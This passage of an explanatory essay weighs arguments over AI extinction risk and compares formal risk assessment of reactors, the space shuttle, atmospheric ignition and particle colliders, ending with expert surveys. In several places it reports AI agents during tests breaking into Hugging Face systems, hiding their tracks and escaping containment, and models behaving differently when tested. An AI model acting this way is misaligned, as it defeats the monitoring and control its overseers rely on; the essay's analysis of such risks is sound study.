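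Her complaint has some support from people who take the risk seriously. *Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even researchers who write at length about loss of control do not first establish what control is. Nobody can estimate how often an undefined event will happen. Coxon admitted that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios, the Los Angeles Times reported in *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). A United Nations scientific panel has since offered a workable definition of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

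A forecast of extinction cannot meet Khlaaf's standard directly. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to record it, and if it didn't, that would not prove a forecast of 10% wrong. But researchers can test many of the steps that would lead to extinction. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, disputes one of them in the Scripps News article. He doubts that an AI system could produce a plague, because the parts of a pathogen have to come together in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake ruins the whole. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both fear extinction and disagree with Xing. Larsen thinks a smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, and Soares suggests it could use an automated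 laboratory.

Xing says that an attempt would probably fail, but an attacker may be able to try many times. With a 1% chance of success each time, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Even if an attacker made a dangerous virus, it would still have to spread despite quarantine and treatment, and reach isolated populations, to kill everyone. Biologists could estimate some of these probabilities much better than AI researchers can, and an event tree would show where to use their estimates.

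Other sceptics explicitly ask for this kind of work. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* questions personal estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as p(doom), but calls for careful study of the pathways to catastrophe and the mathematics behind the claims. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. As a model, it cites the physicists who calculated in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

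### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that new AI methods can appear quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

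These researchers expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

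Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They propose preventing capable systems from gaining power by using methods engineers already know, including monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety limit, and "least privilege", the security rule that a system gets only the access its task requires. People who expect superintelligence reply that it would outwit whoever ran these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They make testable predictions, for example that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

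The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in the argument. The 2025 essay held that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it, but the Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to development and testing. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. They agree with LeCun that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs investment.

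Slow adoption does not hold back criminals. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to change. The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders. Kapoor thinks attackers could have a temporary advantage over the next few years, according to Mediafax's summary of a WIRED article.

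Kapoor and Narayanan still think that events support their main forecast of gradual change. The agents' behaviour came to light and caused a public outcry while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. If that pattern holds, society will get warnings it can learn from. However, the known incidents include only those that somebody noticed. According to the Hindustan Times, the break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. Agents that hid their tracks well may have gone unnoticed, so the known cases probably make agents look easier to catch than they are.

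Critics also question whether earlier technologies are the right reference class for AI. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual impacts don't imply that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that a technology able to improve itself would have no precedent, since cars changed the world but never improved themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and that this pattern is more likely to continue than to give way to a sudden jump.

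Even if they are right about the most likely outcome, formal assessment is mostly about less likely ones. They describe their picture as the median outcome, and someone could agree and still put the chance of a takeover at 5%. Their policy proposals allow for such doubts. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how AI companies run themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier".

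### Who gains from the warnings

According to De Agostini, LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out smaller rivals. Ng told the 2023 Senate forum that large companies were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers, and he suspects the 2026 warnings have the same purpose. Steve Eisman, an investor who profited from the 2008 financial crisis, thinks AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and want a crisis that will produce regulation.

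Others propose different motives. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that the extinction scenarios are "sci-fi" that helps laboratories recruit. The Breakthrough Journal article mentions a theory that executives want to slow the race because it is costing them so much.

Any of these could be true, and readers should give less weight to a warning if the person who issued it had other reasons to do so. But discounting a warning is not evidence that the technology is safe. The motive is also harder to see in Coxon, who gave up his job, than in the head of a company. Constantin says her outlet looked into the wave of warnings that followed his resignation and found imitation rather than coordination.

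The people on the other side also have financial interests. Huang, who opposes a broad slowdown, sells AI chips, and LeCun's company will do better if investors lose faith in language models. LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings serve AI companies, although a campaign could hurt the industry as a whole and still help its largest companies.

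Regulatory capture is a good reason to be careful about who carries out an assessment and who has to pay for it. A $5 million assessment would hardly affect a company that spends $5 billion on a model, but a company that spends $10 million may have to give up. Limiting the rule to frontier AI would spare most small firms this cost. Independent assessors who published their reasoning would make it harder for a large company to exaggerate a danger for its own benefit.

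### Attention to present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called on people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. It argued that such talk suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harm AI is doing now. The philosophers Huw Price and Matthew Connolly replied that the journal had not considered the consequences of being wrong. More recently, in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) accuses the technology world of dreaming up doomsdays while ignoring a real crisis between nuclear powers.

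The argument depends on attention being scarce, so that concern about extinction reduces concern about everything else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured only the public's capacity for worry, and politicians' time and research budgets may be scarcer. But lawmakers can deal with both kinds of risk at once. Constantin notes that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act lists cyberattacks, disinformation and major accidents alongside loss of control.

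If money and time are limited, somebody has to decide how to divide them, and anyone who says present harms deserve more is comparing risks. They could be right even if extinction is fairly likely, as long as spending to prevent it would achieve little.

Some of the dangers that people call neglected are also catastrophic. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present systems could help start a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, concluded in a 2025 report cited by the Los Angeles Times that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access.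 Those safeguards might not help in the case Slovic and Lin describe, where a person with full authority gives the order because AI has distorted their understanding of the situation.

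## What did formal risk assessment achieve for reactors, spacecraft and risky experiments?

People on both sides of the AI dispute appeal to older technologies. Hinton compared the Hugging Face incident to Three Mile Island, and a critic of the extinction warnings cited the physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Engineers and physicists estimated several such dangers before anyone knew the outcomes, so we can check their estimates against what happened.

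### Reactor estimates before 1975

American officials wanted to know the probability of a reactor disaster long before anyone could calculate it. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at about 1 in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the real figure.

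*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) shows that later estimates of the probability of a major reactor accident varied widely. One contractor concluded from the little operating data available that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which mixed data with judgment, ranged from 1 in 100 million down to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff thought both were useless.

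General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, so even their lowest estimate was about 40 billion times General Electric's. Their estimates allowed for common-cause failure, such as a manufacturing defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

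### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a better estimate. The work took about 60 people three years and cost roughly $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team used event trees to lay out thousands of paths to a release of radioactivity, and fault trees to estimate how likely the safety systems were to fail. The fault trees required failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves, and error rates for operators and maintenance crews. The team then estimated the harm from 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather conditions and numbers of people nearby.

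The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most melts to do little damage outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year, or 1 in a million per year for a fleet of 100. The executive summary gave the same 1 in a million chance for a meteor killing that many people in an American town.

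Critics objected to this comparison and to others that set well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, beside very uncertain ones. The charts also left out delayed deaths. For an accident with a probability of 1 in a million per reactor per year, the same summary gave a figure of 170 extra cancers a year for decades, or several thousand in total.

The study's sponsors had expected a core-melt probability of about 1 in a million, so the 1974 draft's figure of 1 in 17,000 shocked them. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk.

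Reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no core melts. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would have been about an 82% chance of seeing no melts in that time, so experience could not confirm the estimate. The estimate depended on the trees, the failure rates, and the team's belief that they had not overlooked an important path to a melt. They admitted that nobody could prove this.

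### The Lewis review

The NRC took over reactor regulation in 1975, and two years later asked an outside group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds on the study's probabilities were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had claimed that its main charts were accurate to within a factor of about five either way.

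Some of the faults made reactors look too safe. Rasmussen's team had not dealt adequately with common-cause failure, and the reviewers doubted its estimate that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. Other faults made reactors look too dangerous, because the team gave operators no credit for improvising. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrates both problems. A worker's candle ignited cables that served several safety systems, and the operators improvised other ways to keep the core cool. The reviewers could not tell whether the faults overstated or understated the risk overall.

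They also found it very hard to follow any calculation through the report, so the report was difficult to check. Lewis explained their position on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. When the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were, he answered, "That's exactly right."

The group still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and told its staff to use PRA cautiously.

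The nuclear industry thought Lewis's group had been too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and, if too optimistic, were off by a factor of less than four. *WASH-1400* (1981) argued from operating experience that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate.

### Three Mile Island and later meltdowns

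In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this combination of a small leak and human error among the main dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect that ranking.

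The Three Mile Island accident disproved the industry's claim that a meltdown was not credible. An industry association had argued in the 1960s that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Rasmussen's team, however, had been too pessimistic about the consequences of a meltdown. They expected molten fuel to burn through the concrete floor eventually, but it stayed inside the steel reactor vessel and little radioactivity escaped.

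The accident's implications for the total probability of a melt are harder to judge. American plants had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so an estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied about a 2% chance of a melt in that time. One accident can't refute a probability, but this one was a good reason to suspect that the estimate was too low. The accident also helped restore support for risk assessment. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history note from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Wellock writes that the official inquiries called for more of it, and by 1982 the NRC was using it to review licences and set inspection priorities.

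The Chernobyl accident destroyed one more core in 1986, and three melted at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. By then, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The five cores lost amount to a rate of about 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year, seven times Rasmussen's estimate. If the losses are counted as three accidents, the rate was about 1 in 4,800, which is four times his estimate and slightly worse than the industry's reviewers had thought possible.

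In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argued that nuclear experts use four defences to keep accidents from discrediting their risk assessments. They may say that the assessment did not really fail, that it was unlike the assessments of other plants, that people broke the rules it assumed they would follow, or that analysts have since corrected it. Experts who always respond in these ways would never count an accident as evidence against the method.

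Each defence can also be true. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the American study never covered, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Over half a century, American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. If the risk is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, as Rasmussen's team estimated for these reactors, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 22%, so the record is compatible with their estimate. It is also compatible with a rate ten times as high, which would produce no more than one melt about 29% of the time.

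The weakest defence is that people broke the rules, because the public is exposed to reactors as people actually run them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* made a similar complaint about later assessments. Analysts assumed that plants had no design problems, although plants reported hundreds every year, and that reactor vessels could not fail, although embrittled steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down. An assessment of an AI company would have the same fault if it assumed that staff always followed the company's security rules.

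### The space shuttle

The shuttle flew often enough to provide a clearer test of risk estimates. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the inquiry, asked NASA's engineers and heard estimates of about 1 in 100, as Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

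NASA had based the low figure on engineering judgment, without a full PRA. Feynman compared it with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring this below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. His estimate from this simple reference class was much closer to the truth than the managers' figure.

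The shuttle flew 135 missions, and NASA lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia* (2003), a rate of about 1 in 68. If the true risk per mission had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been less than 1 in a million.

Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used a PRA built on 30 years of flights to re-estimate the risk of the early missions. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. It barely fell over the first 25 missions because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and came down mostly after the two accidents had exposed them. At 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had only about an 8% chance of safely completing the 24 missions before *Challenger*, so either it was lucky or the later estimate is somewhat too high.

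The analysts who made that estimate already knew how both shuttles had been lost. Six months before the *Challenger* launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals called O-rings could fail and cause deaths. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first but gave way when NASA objected. A better estimate would have helped only if the managers had been willing to act on it.

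### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised a danger that, unlike failures of reactor pipes or shuttle rockets, had no past record to study. His calculations suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might start runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, found unjustified assumptions in the calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in 1982, as quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

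Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in report LA-602. Fusion could spread through the air only if it released energy faster than the hot gas lost energy as radiation. They compared these rates over a range of temperatures, and deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen nuclei would react. The losses were always larger, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose, until the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* The physicists called this "disquieting". But only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach such temperatures, and even then a further kind of energy loss would keep the air from igniting.

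The physicists did calculations before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945. But Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, and the report stayed secret until 1973, so nobody outside the project could have checked the reasoning before the test.

LA-602 contains no probability. The number people usually quote comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Buck reported that Compton had decided to stop the work if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced this figure. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe suggested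 that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he probably said it. If so, he was prepared to accept a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.3 billion people.

The physicists' reasoning was strong because they needed only a limit, and the limit held even when they exaggerated the danger. The same laboratory did much worse when it needed an exact answer. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected it to yield 4–8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008, *Probing the Improbable*). Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

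### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and some people feared that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), called the creation of strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". Strangelets are lumps of a hypothetical form of matter, and one of the wrong kind could absorb ordinary atoms, grow, and eventually consume the Earth.

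For that to happen, several unlikely things would all have to be true. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes two physicists who went through them in order, in effect describing an event tree in words. Strangelets would have to exist (conceivable), form fairly stable lumps (unlikely), carry a negative charge (theory favours otherwise) and be small enough for RHIC to make (exceedingly unlikely). Physicists found the theoretical case reassuring, but strange matter is complicated and their models of it disagreed.

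The reviewers therefore looked for evidence that depended less on theory. High-energy particles from space have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, in collisions that resemble those in a collider. A review team commissioned by Brookhaven used this to set an upper limit on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. The limit ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. Another team used data on exploding stars to set a limit of 1 in 50 million.

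Kent multiplied these limits by a world population of six billion. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to an average of 120 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 60,000. He also found serious errors in how the reviewers had described their results. The team that had used exploding stars claimed it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but over that time their limit on the risk adds up to about 1, so it does not rule out the near-certain destruction of the Earth. In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven team described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

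The Brookhaven team withdrew those remarks after Kent's criticism and argued that theory alone was convincing enough. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never asked the government to approve the experiment again based on the revised argument, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the original paper. *The Black Hole Case* adds that the press had lost interest after the safety reports and did not return to the story.

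Kent stressed that an upper limit is not an estimate. A limit of 1 in 100,000 means only that the evidence cannot exclude a risk that large, and the real risk could be zero. But he thought society should decide in advance what limit it requires. He calculated that matching existing radiation policy would require the annual probability of catastrophe to be no more than about 1 in a quadrillion, even giving no weight to future generations. Neither team's limits were close to this low, so anyone who accepts his standard has to rely mainly on theory. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends assigning some scientists to find flaws in the safety case.

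Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different flaw in the argument. Even if such disasters were common, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had escaped them, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. After correcting for this, they calculated that the risk was less than 1 in a trillion per year. This limit was lower than the earlier one, but when RHIC started, nobody knew that the correction would lower it.

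### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this kind of problem into a general argument. Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The report's authors have really calculated the risk on the assumption that their own reasoning is sound. Anyone who wants the overall risk has to consider both possibilities, that it is sound and that it is flawed, and give each its weight. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

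P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the total risk. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a billion. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

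These chances of a mistake are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The exploding-star analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the limit the analysis was meant to support.

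"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible mistakes in a risk assessment into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20–40 million years, but his theory failed because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but an inadequate model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. An argument is sound only if all three parts are, and a reviewer can examine each part separately.

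One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean the real risk is lower. This is true of ordinary estimates, but a figure of 1 in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows a way for a pencil to end the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. They also allow for a flaw in their own argument. In their example, the risk if the report's argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000. Even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's figure should stand, a reader should still raise 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

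The weak point is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. It is a subjective probability, usually with no data behind it, and it largely determines the answer. Each calculation in the table starts from a claimed risk of 1 in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
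| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |

The last row, where the correction only doubles the risk, applies to a physicist who would still think the catastrophe absurd if someone found an error in the safety report. The formula can't show that this physicist is wrong, but using it requires them to state how much of their confidence depends on the report and how much on everything else they know.

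The best reply to the argument is to give several independent reasons for thinking an experiment is safe, so that one mistake does not undo them all. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this in 2008 for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. They argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes without causing harm. If both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

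The LHC's safety assessors published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. That figure can only describe the risk if the reasoning is right, because any human argument has a greater chance than that of being wrong. Ord and colleagues admired the three-part safety case but did not think it was enough. If society would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low.

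The formula affects low and high estimates of AI risk very differently. If there is even a 1% chance that Ng's reasoning is wrong, the total risk will be more than double his figure of 1 in 10 million unless the risk in that case is at most 1 in 100,000. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% changes much less. If he is as likely to be wrong as right, and the risk is 10% if he is right and 1% if he is wrong, the total is 5.5%, which most people would still find alarming.

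### Asilomar and grading without numbers

Biologists in the 1970s managed a new danger without estimating its probability. They had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that an altered microbe could escape and spread disease. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume.

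The scientists graded experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each grade to a level of containment. Containment included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and laboratories with controlled airflow, and biological ones, mainly bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experiments failed to produce the feared results.

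No known epidemic came from this research, though the danger may have been small all along. The scheme let work continue while evidence came in, and it was easy to loosen, which fits Collingridge's advice to favour reversible choices. The scientists had to judge likelihood to grade the experiments, but only well enough to decide which were worse than others.

AI developers could copy the grading more easily than the containment, because AI agents may look for a way out and a weakened bacterium does not. In OpenAI's test, the agents found a way out and shared it with each other.

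### Why rankings did better than totals

Rasmussen's team was right to worry about small leaks even though its estimate of the total risk was uncertain. If analysts underestimate every failure rate by a factor of three, for example, the total will be much too low, but the most dangerous accident path will often still rank first. Lewis and colleagues recommended using PRA to map accident paths even where data were poor, but advised against using it for absolute probabilities unless the data were adequate and analysts could quantify the uncertainty.

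A ranking can still go wrong if the analysts make a large mistake about just one item. The reviewers were unconvinced by how low Rasmussen's team ranked fires. Writing down the assumptions makes such mistakes easier to find. Kent could correct the collider reviews because the physicists had published their limits and the reasoning behind them. Critics could attack General Electric's figure of 1 in 400 trillion because it implied that shared causes of failure hardly existed. Compton gave a figure with no working, so people could only doubt it.

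Overall risk assessments were most trustworthy when they relied mainly on a settled theory. To determine whether the air would ignite, physicists compared energy gained with energy lost, which they understood well, and reached a firm answer without a probability. The LHC review drew on several theories and on observations of stars. The theory of strange matter was much less settled, so the RHIC reviewers relied on the Moon's survival as evidence of safety. Engineers understood the physics of reactors and shuttles, but their total risk estimates also depended on maintenance, management and combinations of faults, for which no theory exists. Only years of operation could correct those estimates, and some corrections came from accidents.

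Researchers have no theory that predicts which goals an AI system will acquire in training, so an assessor cannot rule out a takeover the way LA-602 ruled out igniting the atmosphere. The assessor can measure how often a monitor misses a deceptive answer or an agent escapes from a sandbox, much as engineers measure how often a valve sticks. Unlike valves, however, frontier models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

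## Can a catastrophe that has never happened be given a probability?

AI has no record of catastrophes to count and no settled theory for calculating their likelihood, so people who want an overall probability have mostly asked experts to estimate one. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10% for human extinction or something comparably bad. In a forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3%, and people with excellent records at predicting world events gave 0.38%. A government's choice of which figure to trust could determine whether it thinks drastic restrictions on AI are worthwhile, but it would first need a reason to think that any of these figures reflects the danger and not just the respondents' mood.

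### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from about 18,500 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. Each person received one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random.

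| What the researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the people asked only about loss of control (second row) gave higher answers, and this small change of wording doubled the median. A gap this large between the two means would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps people find a specific route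 to disaster easier to imagine.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, about 10%. The team analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more.

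Opinion had shifted less since 2023 than the doubling of the median suggests. People favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them answer 10% or higher. Across the three versions of the question, 51% now did. The mean on the general question rose by only about two percentage points. The answers were given 19 months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they don't reflect any effect it had on researchers' opinions.

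The researchers also disagreed about what to do. When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace.

### How much the wording matters

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of AI Impacts' 2023 extinction question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. She admits, however, that the word "disempowerment" makes the question so broad that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

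The survey's questions about timing give stronger evidence that wording matters. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart, and still 56 years apart in the next survey.

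In an experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of graduates asked in the ordinary way, so many people who say "5%" may only mean that they think extinction is unlikely.

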